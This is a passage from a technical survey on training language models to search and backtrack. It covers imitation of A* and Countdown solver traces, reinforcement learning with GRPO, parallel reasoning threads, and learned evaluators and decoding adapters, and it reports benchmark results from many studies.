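A model that imitates A\* exactly also reproduces its unnecessary search steps, so the researchers then trained the model to produce shorter traces. To get varied traces to choose from, they had trained it on runs in which A\* broke ties and ordered child states at random. They sampled 32 traces for each training puzzle and selected the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. If it was shorter than the original trace, they replaced the original with it in the training set. They trained the model on the new set for another 10,000 steps, then repeated the process twice. The resulting model is Searchformer.

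| Training | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A\* traces | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| A\* traces | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

On puzzles where Searchformer found an optimal plan, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. It still isn't faster in practice, because every token requires a pass through the network and ordinary solvers handle these puzzles easily. The training procedure also selected traces only for being shorter and ending in an optimal plan, without checking the steps in between, so a trace may no longer describe a valid run of A\*.

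The gains on Sokoban are modest. The largest model trained on solutions alone solved slightly more puzzles than Searchformer, and the best results differ by only a few puzzles out of 200. The stronger argument for traces is that they let a small model match a large one with fewer examples. In the mazes, models trained on traces beat larger models trained on ten times as many solutions. But each trace was about ten times as long as a bare solution, so training on traces required fewer problems but not less text.

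### Guided-ReST

Searchformer's loop can only select from what the model already writes, so it has nothing to keep if the model never finds a good route through a puzzle. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*, by Moon, Park and Song, addresses this limitation by using known solutions as landmarks.

Giving the model part of the solution as a hint made it search much better, but it would have been very unlikely to write many of the resulting traces without the hint, which makes them awkward to train on. Guided-ReST instead works the solution into a trace that is otherwise the model's own.

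One puzzle has the numbers 84, 2, 14 and 15, the target 26, and the solution 84 − 2 × (14 + 15). The model starts an ordinary search and tries several first moves, among them 84 ÷ 14 = 6. The program picks one of these first moves at random, replaces it with the correct one, 14 + 15 = 29, and deletes everything after it. The model continues the search from 84, 2 and 29. The program then does the same with the next correct move, 2 × 29 = 58, and so on until the trace reaches 26. Earlier wrong moves stay in, so the finished trace contains plausible mistakes followed by a recovery. The researchers fine-tune the model on these traces and repeat the process.

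They compared it with plain reinforced self-training (ReST), which samples traces, keeps the successful ones and trains on those. The three rows below give results on Countdown puzzles with familiar targets, for models that all start from Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search traces | 55.3% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Then ReST | 62.3% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
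| Then Guided-ReST | 62.7% | 84.6% | 96.8% |

Adding landmarks to ReST barely changed the solve rate on a single attempt but raised it by 20 percentage points with 32 attempts. ReST made the model more consistent on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, but the model still could not solve about a quarter of puzzles. With Guided-ReST, it could solve most of these, though not reliably. Even occasional successes matter a great deal for Countdown, where an exact verifier can identify them, and for any later reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reward. After reinforcement learning, the model was about twice as token-efficient.

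The benefit was smaller in code repair, where the method works on whole attempts at a program instead of single steps. On CodeContests, ReST raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@32 from 25.8% to 30.4% and Guided-ReST to 33.9%. The method also needs a known solution to every training problem, which is easy to get for Countdown but harder for most tasks people want models to do.

### How imitation goes wrong

The most obvious problem is the length of the traces. Lehnert and colleagues warn that an A\* trace may grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and a five-number Countdown search can already overflow a small model's context many times over. Some outputs then stop at the token cap with no answer, and these are worth counting separately from wrong answers. Length can also skew the training data, which is harder to notice. If developers drop every trace that doesn't fit, the model trains only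 on problems that the solver happened to finish quickly.

A model can also learn inefficient behaviour from the solver that produced its training data. Gandhi and colleagues print one training trace for reaching 18 from 24, 36, 44 and 74. The solver computes 74 − 44 = 30 and then 36 − 24 = 12, so only 30 − 12 remains. Because it searches breadth-first, it generates 24 more nodes on other branches before doing that subtraction. A model trained on such traces learns to delay the obvious last step. Qin and colleagues name two versions of the problem, a bias towards the search order in the data and excessive verbosity. Neither can be detected from accuracy alone, but both can be detected from the number of states visited per solved problem, especially when it is compared with the length of a direct solution.

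Phua and colleagues found a less visible fault in a 6-million-parameter transformer they trained on full traces of solvers for logic and graph-colouring problems. The model's decisions to continue or backtrack varied with the route to a state, even when the state was identical. These decisions should depend only on the state, because two routes to the same state leave the same options open. The model had learned to rely on patterns in the history that happened to predict backtracking in the training data. Researchers can detect this fault by giving a model the same state with two different histories and comparing its decisions.

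Phua and colleagues use a fixed mask to stop each decision from drawing on earlier ones, while leaving the problem statement and the current state visible. With the mask, the decisions were identical. The method needs a program to write out the full state at every step, including which alternatives the search has tried, so hand-written code again handles part of the search. They suggest that pretrained models may have the same fault, but their evidence comes from small models trained from scratch.

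### Teaching pretrained models to search

Most work from 2025 and 2026 starts from models that can already read, write and calculate. These models have much less to learn than the one in Stream of Search, so attention has shifted to which traces make the best training data.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that next-token training on a mix of solvers should not, in principle, make a model begin breadth-first and drift into depth-first halfway through. The ideal prediction is an average over the strategies, each weighted by how probable it is given the text so far. At the start, two equally common strategies each get a weight of one half. Once the trace contains a move that only depth-first search would make, depth-first has a weight of 1 from then on.

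Qwen3-4B-Base was fine-tuned on puzzles about converting resources, with rules such as "one A and one B make one D". An answer counted as correct only if the whole trace was also valid. The model trained on both breadth-first and depth-first search scored 99.2%, against 98.8% for breadth-first alone and 97.7% for depth-first alone. Labelling the strategy in the prompt didn't help. With eight samples per problem and no instruction about which strategy to use, the mixed model produced both a correct breadth-first and a correct depth-first solution to 94.5% of problems.

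Across 24,000 traces from models of four sizes at various stages of training, 92% of first errors came at steps where the trace had to record whether a state the search had reached was new or already visited. The error rate at these steps was below 0.3%, but an average trace had over 70 of them, and about a fifth of the traces had their first error at one. Correcting one such error and letting the model continue raised its success rate from 16.5% to 45.4%. Phua and colleagues found something similar in depth-first traces, where the hard part for a transformer was keeping track of which states the search had already visited.

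The most efficient solver isn't necessarily the best one to imitate. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to write proofs from facts and rules stated in English. Their format replaces A\*'s cost figures with the rule and premises behind each step, so that a program can check the proof, which it can't do from Searchformer's trace alone. They compared three solvers: one with no estimate of the remaining cost, one with a rough estimate, and one with the true value.

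On a set of short proofs, the informed solvers produced better training data than the uninformed one. On a set with a much larger search space, the model that imitated the solver with perfect information wrote efficient proofs but got fewer of them right, probably because that solver goes straight to the goal without showing how it chose the route, so the model has to guess. Training on the uninformed solver's traces gave the highest accuracy but many useless steps. Both models had started near 0%. After further reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 93.5% on the short proofs, compared with 79.6% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had only seen examples in its prompt.

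Traces can also come from the model's own failures. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) let a small model explore while an exact checker marks its invalid branches. Each failed branch becomes a training example that teaches the model to backtrack to the node where the branch left a workable path, and to give the reason. When the trained model backtracks, a program deletes the failed branch from its context and can leave a short note in its place, so the search is partly learned and partly external. The trained model solved 13 percentage points more problems than a model fine-tuned only on correct solutions in Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, 17 to 18 points more in four-by-four Sudoku, and 72.7 points more in a maze-like graph where the model sees only the exits from its current node. The graph task is close to impossible without backtracking, so the result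 shows that the model learned to recover from dead ends but gives little evidence of how often other tasks require it.

Mathematics and other open-ended reasoning have no clear list of search states to log. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) mixes ordinary correct solutions with examples that teach when and where to go back. Each example covers a single step back, on the assumption that a model can repeat the step to go back further. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) turns trees from Monte Carlo tree search into prose by joining a wrong branch to the right one with a stock phrase such as "Wait, this seems off". The resulting traces read like a reasoning model's output, but the branch after the phrase always succeeds, which is often not the case in real searches.

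*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares the output of OpenAI's o1 with synthetic traces modelled on tree search and finds jumps in logic and returns to earlier points in both. This similarity is weak evidence that o1 learned from such traces, since a model could develop the same patterns through reinforcement learning alone.

Meta's *ASTRO* (2025) is the clearest test of the approach on mathematics. It rewrote tree searches as natural-language reasoning with reflection and backtracking, then trained Llama 3 models on them. It used Llama because many open reproductions of reasoning models had started from models that already showed some search behaviour. Accuracy rose by 16.0 percentage points on MATH-500, 26.9 on AMC 2023 and 20.0 on AIME 2024, all sets of competition problems. These gains were measured after a further round of reinforcement learning, so they can't be credited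 to imitation alone.

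## Improving the learned search with reinforcement learning

A model that imitates search traces can learn only the kinds of search that someone has written down. Reinforcement learning removes that restriction by training the model on its own attempts. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nobody tells the model when to backtrack, but backtracking becomes more common if the attempts that contain it succeed more often.

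### One update on four sampled answers

The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. It is hard to decide which of an answer's tokens deserve the credit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, survey the options and find that nearly all current methods use the final result instead of estimating the value of each step. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network as a value function and gives credit for doing better than that network predicts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same problem instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

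Suppose the model samples four answers to the Countdown puzzle with 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10.

| Answer | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried 8 − 6, hit a dead end, went back and found (8 − 6) × (4 + 1) | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Hit the same dead end and gave up | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Offered 8 + 6 − 4, which leaves out the 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Made an arithmetic mistake | 0 | −0.58 |

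The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73. Training then maximises the following objective, in the form that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, use:

average over the group of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − α, 1 + α) × Aᵢ) − β × (distance from a reference model)

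Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and ρᵢ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Raising the probability of answer 1 improves the objective only until ρ₁ reaches 1 + α, so with α = 0.2 there is no further gain once the answer is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. Lowering the probability of each of the other three answers improves the objective only until that probability has fallen by 20%. The last term penalises large departures from the starting model, and some training recipes omit it.

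Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so the update makes the dead end in answer 1 more likely and the same dead end in answer 2 less likely. Over many puzzles, the updates roughly cancel out for moves that appear equally often in good and bad answers. Going back after a dead end appears mostly in good answers, so it becomes more likely.

A simple calculation shows how fast such a habit can grow. Suppose the model backtracks from a dead end with probability p, and succeeds with probability s₁ if it does and s₀ if it doesn't. The average reward is p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀. Its slope with respect to the logit (the raw score from which the model computes p) is p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀). If p = 0.2, s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 0, the slope is 0.08. If the model instead backtracks from only one in a thousand dead ends, the slope is about 0.0005, which is 160 times smaller. A habit that the model almost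 never shows will therefore grow very slowly at first, however useful it is.

Problems also have to be of the right difficulty, because if all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not its steps are valid.

### Stream of Search after tuning

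Gandhi and colleagues tried two existing methods on their Stream of Search model, which had learned Countdown by imitating 12 simple solvers. The first, Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, as ReST does. They collected 100,000 correct traces per round and stopped after three rounds, when accuracy levelled off. The second, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), uses a copy of the model as a value network, and the reward depended on both correctness and length. The model solved about 5 percentage points more of the new puzzles after STaR than before, and about 6 points more after APA.

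The more striking results come from puzzles in the training set. The tuned models solved about 36% of 10,000 puzzles that a solver had failed to solve when the researchers generated the data. This is a solve rate, not a gain over the untuned model, and another of the 12 solvers could have solved some of these puzzles. The tuned models solved about 4% of a separate set of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 could solve.

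The 4% is better evidence that the model had surpassed the solvers it learned from, because copying any one of them perfectly would have scored zero. But it could have come about without a clever new strategy. The solvers discard branches by fixed rules, and a model that sometimes ignores those rules will find some of the discarded solutions by chance. The tuned models did search differently, as both visited more of the states favoured by the factor score, and the APA model's search overlapped less with the solvers' than it had before tuning. Both also made fewer arithmetic errors and found solutions after visiting fewer states, so part of the improvement came from carrying out the search more accurately.

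### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of training the standard way to build a reasoning model in 2025. Its developers had first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, using one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1 itself used four stages to fix this:

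1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a few thousand long, readable solutions. Developers call this a cold start.
2. Run reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Sample many solutions from the resulting model and keep the good ones, about 600,000 in all. Add about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tune the pretrained model on the whole set.
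4. Run reinforcement learning again on a wider range of requests, using learned reward models where no exact check exists.

The developers also fine-tuned smaller models on the examples from the third stage. This distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, lets a small model learn to carry out long searches without reinforcement learning of its own.

The training recipe includes a lot of imitation. Reinforcement learning finds which kinds of search work, and fine-tuning then trains on cleaner examples of them.

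### What the starting model must already do

The same training can work well on one model and poorly on another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with PPO, using four attempts per puzzle and 250 training steps. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

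The researchers looked for four habits in the models' outputs:

- Verification: checking a result, for example by noticing that 8 × 35 = 280 is too high.
- Backtracking: giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: aiming for an intermediate number first.
- Backward chaining: starting from the target and asking what could produce it.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't make a model backtrack often.

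To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen habits. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Solutions that were all wrong but showed the same habits worked just as well. Placeholder text of the same length did not, and accuracy stayed at 30–35%. Llama therefore needed examples of how to search more than correct answers or longer outputs, and it could learn from the reward which searches succeed.

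When the priming data contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried one formula after another until one worked. A drop in written checks therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped checking.

The experiment shows that backtracking examples are enough, but not that a model needs all four habits. Every priming set that taught any habit included backtracking, so the effect of verification alone is unknown. The main comparison also covered only two small models and used a game that rewards trial and error. To check whether they had simply taught Llama to play Countdown, the researchers continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematics text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits. Llama again matched Qwen.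 Similar text without the habits gave little improvement.

### A proof that a transformer can learn to backtrack

Yang, Huang and colleagues proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) that a transformer can learn depth-first search from a reward given only at the end of the search, without example searches or rewards for individual moves.

The task is to find a goal at one leaf of a hidden tree, where every internal node has k children. At each step, the model receives the current node's identity and type (internal, wrong leaf or goal). It can move to any child or to the parent. The attempt ends if the model makes an impossible move or repeats a move from the same node.

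The proof is for a simplified transformer with two attention heads, which look up earlier items in the context. One head finds the moves already made from the current node and makes them less likely. The other makes "up" more likely at a wrong leaf and less likely at an internal node. Once the model has tried every child of a node, the first head has made all the downward moves unlikely, so "up" becomes the most likely move even though the second head makes it less likely there. Together the two heads carry out depth-first search, choosing randomly among untried children.

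Training starts on trees one level deep, which teaches the model to return from a wrong leaf and not to repeat itself. Its success on trees of depth l still falls in proportion to 1/k^(l−1), because it hasn't learned to leave an internal node whose children have all failed. Training on trees two levels deep teaches it to do this, and it then succeeds with probability close to 1 on any such tree up to a chosen maximum depth L.

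However, the proof's bound on the number of second-stage training steps grows as k^L. The model trains only on shallow trees, but it must become extremely accurate on them because even a small error rate adds up over a long search. In the researchers' test, with three children per node and trees up to four levels deep, the second stage took 49,600 steps.

This result fits what happened to Llama. The simplified transformer starts with every move equally likely, so it backtracks often from the beginning. On a one-level tree with three children, random moves reach the goal about 28% of the time, so the model has plenty of successes to learn from. A language model choosing among 100,000 tokens is not guaranteed to succeed often enough by chance. The proof also assumes an environment that keeps track of the tree and labels wrong leaves, whereas a language model solving Countdown in text has to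 do both itself. The proof shows that the reward can produce backtracking, but not that the same two-head mechanism operates in large models.

Every complete search finds the goal, but some take longer when certain branches are more likely than others to hold it. Yang and colleagues prove that discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, favours a search that tries the likeliest branches first. In a language model, a reward that depends on length could serve a similar purpose.

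### New solutions or better odds

In the proof, the untrained model could already find the goal by luck. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes lucky successes more frequent. A made-up example with two problems shows why the answer depends on how many attempts a model gets.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
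|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt but far worse with 128, because it no longer finds the rare solution to problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one or a few attempts, but the originals overtook them given tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The trend was the same for code and visual mathematics.

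Lucky guessing explains little of the original model's success. When the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Code is also very unlikely to pass unit tests by chance. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

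Yue and colleagues also tracked one model during training. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, gave similar results. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature reversed only part of the drop in pass@256. By contrast, a model distilled by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed the model it started from at every number of attempts. Guided-ReST had also extended what a model could solve by using outside solutions.

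Yue and colleagues conclude that current training doesn't produce new reasoning and that the original model sets the limit. Their finding that training loses rare solutions is well supported for the models they tested. Their claim that all the trained model's reasoning already existed in the original has weaker support, including a comparison of text probabilities on only two AIME problems. They also leave open whether much longer training would change the outcome. Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k.

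*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually easier ones first. The order could matter a great deal, because a problem that the model never solves produces no update, and practice on easier problems can help the model solve it.

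The tree-search proof supports this side of the argument. Suppose that after the first stage the model succeeds on a four-level tree with probability 1/3^(4−1) = 1/27, the rate for three children per node. Its pass@256 is then already above 99.9%, as is the finished model's, so this measure shows almost no gain from the second stage, even though the model had acquired a general procedure for leaving exhausted branches that worked at depths absent from its training. A high pass@k before training shows that the model can reach a solution within k attempts, but it doesn't show that the model has a dependable way of finding one.

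Both sides can be right about the same model, because training can make it reliably use a strategy that it previously found only rarely and by chance, but can also stop it from finding other solutions that it used to reach occasionally. Someone with an exact verifier and enough compute for hundreds of samples should test the original model before assuming that the trained one is better.

### Branching into parallel threads

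In the methods so far, the model writes its whole search in one stream. Generating one token after another is slow, and failed attempts fill up the context. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) trains a model to split its search into threads that run at the same time. Fixed schemes such as best-of-n also run in parallel, but here the model decides when to branch, how many branches to create, and what each branch should do.

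The model has two operations for managing threads, spawn and join. With spawn, the main thread writes a list of messages, one for each new child thread. The serving program starts the children together, using the same model, and each receives only its own message. A child finishes with join, which sends a message it writes back to the main thread. In Countdown, a child returns the solution if it finds one and leaves out its failed attempts. The main thread then continues generating from its earlier text and the returned messages.

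In the puzzle with the numbers 22, 26, 31 and 53 and a target of 27, the main thread might try a few first moves, then hand two promising positions to separate child threads. If one child thread fails after a thousand tokens, those tokens never enter the main thread's context.

Training followed the Stream of Search approach. A program generated 500,000 searches that sent some branches to child threads. A 228-million-parameter model learned to imitate these searches, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded it for correct answers. The comparison model learned to write similar searches in a single stream. Three results compare the two models, each with a different resource held equal.

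| Held equal | Parallel threads | Single stream | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A context window of about 4,000 tokens | 83.4% | 60.0% | Each thread has its own window, so the parallel model writes more in total |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 80.1% | 66.6% | The single-stream figure is a majority vote over seven samples |
| About 5 seconds per puzzle | 75.2% | 57.3% | The child threads run on extra processors |

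The parallel model leads by 13.5 points when both models use the same total number of tokens, which is the fairest comparison of search quality. Majority voting is a weak way to use extra samples in Countdown, because a program can check every answer, but the parallel model also beat the single-stream model's pass@8, by 80.1% to 68.4% at about 24,000 tokens. With fewer than 4,000 tokens, the parallel model did worse because it uses some of them to manage its threads.

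Pan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the parallel model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. It also raised the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2 and made the threads longer. When they made the model use ten threads, its accuracy was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after, so the training had taught it to search more but not to choose better moves with a given amount of search. This adds a third possibility to the dispute over pass@k and is a good reason to report how much a model writes alongside how often it succeeds. The single-stream model gained only 2.7 points from the same training, perhaps because its context window left it little room to search more.

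### Parallel threads in mathematics

As with single-stream search, the first difficulty in mathematics is finding training examples. Zheng and colleagues asked an existing model to write solutions with parallel branches. It used the format correctly on 83.7% of easy school problems but on none of the harder competition-style ones. For Parallel-R1, they therefore taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model the format on easy problems, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to hard ones.

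The best version averaged 48.9% on four sets of problems, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO without parallel branches. How often the model branched depended heavily on what the reward covered. In a variant that kept the branches strictly separate, the model branched in 13.6% of solutions when rewarded only for accuracy. Rewarding branching as well raised this to 80.3%, but accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. Alternating between the two rewards gave 63.0% branching and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

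During training, the branches moved towards the end of the solutions. At first the model used them to look for an answer, and later mostly to check one it already had. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues encouraged branching for the first 200 steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. Branching declined, but accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, higher than with ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the early branching helped the model explore. That is plausible, but a peak on a 30-problem test is a noisy measure.

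*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which already wrote long solutions, and aimed to make it faster without losing accuracy. GPT-5 rewrote 959 of the model's solutions into parallel form. The model learned from these and from 17,491 of its own correct parallel solutions before reinforcement learning began. The reward included a small bonus for correct solutions whose longest chain of dependent tokens was short compared with the total number of tokens.

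This bonus exposed a weakness in GRPO. If all four sampled answers are correct and earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the average reward is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.022. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A trivial difference in speed then counts about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Lian and colleagues subtracted the average but didn't divide, which keeps these advantages between −0.03 and +0.03. On AIME 2024, the change raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.9% and shortened the longest chain.

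Across six sets of problems, ThreadWeaver's accuracy was 71.9%, against 72.2% for the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The average length of the longest chain fell from 15,100 tokens to 13,200. The speedup, measured in tokens, ranged from 1.03 times on AIME 2025 to 1.53 times on Minerva, where many problems split into independent calculations. When the researchers timed 50 problems with the threads spread over four processors, the solutions arrived 1.14 times faster.

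Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, separate subtasks, which are independent calculations that the answer depends on, from trials, in which the branches try rival ideas and only one may work. Only trials are really search, since the answer needs every subtask. To make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, for example, one branch might try (9 + 9) × (10 − 6) and get 72, while another finds that 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 is 24. The researchers labelled the steps that could run in parallel in the output of nine models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up between 50.6% and 76.1% of these steps, depending on the model, although for the commercial models the researchers could label only summaries of the reasoning.

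They then trained Qwen3-8B to mark both kinds of branch, and rewarded it for using them in correct solutions. Rewarding trials gave the best average accuracy on four sets of problems, 84.7%, compared with 81.0% for ThreadWeaver. The longest chain was about the same length in both. After fine-tuning alone, before reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.2%.

Zhang and colleagues report an acceleration ratio of about 1.7, calculated as the total number of tokens divided by the length of the longest chain. A model can raise this ratio by writing extra branches, even if the answer arrives no sooner. Their timings on AIME 2024 are more informative. Parallel execution was 1.38 to 1.62 times faster than sequential execution, depending on problem difficulty.

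## Learning one part of the search and fixing the rest

Reinforcement learning on a whole model can change every part of its search. Developers can instead keep a hand-written outer procedure and train one component, often with the language model frozen. They then know which decisions come from training, and they can replace that component if it fails.

| Trained component | What it decides | Training signal | What people still set |
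|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | How promising a partial answer is | Final results of many sampled answers | Tree width and depth, selection rule |
| Sampling settings | How random the next token should be | Correct answers, a hand-built score, or reference text | Range of settings, token cap |
| Exploration counts | How familiar a branch is | Random labels attached to visited states | Selection formula, exploration constant |
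| Generation order | Which blanks to fill next | Correctness and speed, or recordings of a hand-written rule | Block length, speed setting |

### Evaluators

Tree of Thoughts prompts a model to score partial solutions, which works only if the model can score them well. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to do the scoring. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each reasoning task, sampled many answers to the training problems, and checked the results. They then trained a second copy of the model to predict the final result from each partial answer.

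Training minimises the squared error of the prediction, so the best prediction is the average result, and nobody has to label individual steps. In Countdown, for example, an evaluator trained on random continuations would learn a value of about 1/8 for a position where the numbers 1, 4 and 14 are left and the target is 10.

The table shows accuracy when the fine-tuned Llama model proposed the steps and different evaluators guided a breadth-first search.

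| Evaluator | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 52.5% | 64.8% |

Search did worse than no search when the prompted Llama model was the evaluator. The trained evaluator also generalised to steps proposed by GPT-3.5, which it had not seen in training, but its lead over GPT-3.5's own ratings shrank to 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on the Game of 24.

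On GSM8K, the gain came more from the learned scores than from the tree. Sampling whole answers and taking a vote weighted by a learned score reached 52.3% with about as many generated tokens as the tree search. Tree search helped more on other tasks. On the Game of 24, the weighted vote reached 50.6% with almost twice as many tokens as the tree search. In chess endgames, where a game can run to 50 moves, the best tree search won 98.8% of games, compared with 73.8% for the best sampled candidates.

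The settings left to the user mattered as much as the evaluator. Allowing 50 candidate steps per node instead of 6 raised one search's accuracy on the Game of 24 from 43.8% to 80.7%.

Feng and colleagues also tried one round of the training loop used by AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, by fine-tuning the model on solutions that the search had found. Accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on correct answers from ordinary sampling gave up to 47.5%, so the tree search added very little as a source of training data.

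*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts the idea to long reasoning. It trains an evaluator on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models. Every token gets the label of the finished trace: correct, incorrect, or cut off at the length limit. The search extends several traces by a block of tokens and keeps those that the evaluator rates highest. This avoids having to define a single reasoning step, which DeepSeek-R1's developers had found difficult.

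A trained evaluator can be too inaccurate to guide tree search. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the step-scoring model built for it. Tree search used more compute than best-of-n but brought no statistically significant gain, though a test on only 23 problems could easily have missed a modest one. They attributed the result to scores that became less reliable deeper into a solution and generalised poorly to unfamiliar problems. A more extensive search also has more chances to select steps that were wrongly scored too high.

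### Sampling settings

Most systems use one temperature for a whole task, although a proof may need variety when choosing an approach and none when copying a number. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains small policies, called decoding adapters, to choose the decoding settings while the language model stays frozen. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes choices more likely when they lead to a correct final answer.

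The sequence-level adapter reads the prompt and picks one configuration for the whole answer from a short menu. To build the menu, the researchers tested many configurations on validation problems and repeatedly added the one that most improved results when each problem used its best configuration from the menu. They also told the adapter how many answers it could sample. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with a mixture of prompt styles.

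| Task | Best baseline without learning | Sequence-level adapter |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 72.1% | 74.2% |
| MATH, pass@8 | 77.1% | 79.8% |
| CodeContests, pass@1 | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeContests, pass@8 | 29.1% | 32.5% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row except MATH pass@8, so the gains are probably real but their size is uncertain.

The token-level adapter chooses among four temperatures before every token, using the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. On MATH, it raised pass@1 from 72.1% with greedy decoding to 82.3%, or to 78.0% when it didn't know how many tokens were left. With plainer prompts, pass@1 rose from 71.3% to 80.8%. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the adapter changed only the temperature. Its single answer was correct more often than the best fixed setting produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts. It would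 be worth repeating the comparison on one's own model before relying on the adapter.

The sequence-level adapter trained on MATH also worked on code. It solved 17.9% of CodeContests problems, about as many as an adapter trained on code without budget information (17.1%). On AIME 2025 with long reasoning turned on, it scored 71.1%, against 65.6% in the model's technical report. Su and colleagues did not rerun that baseline themselves, so other differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

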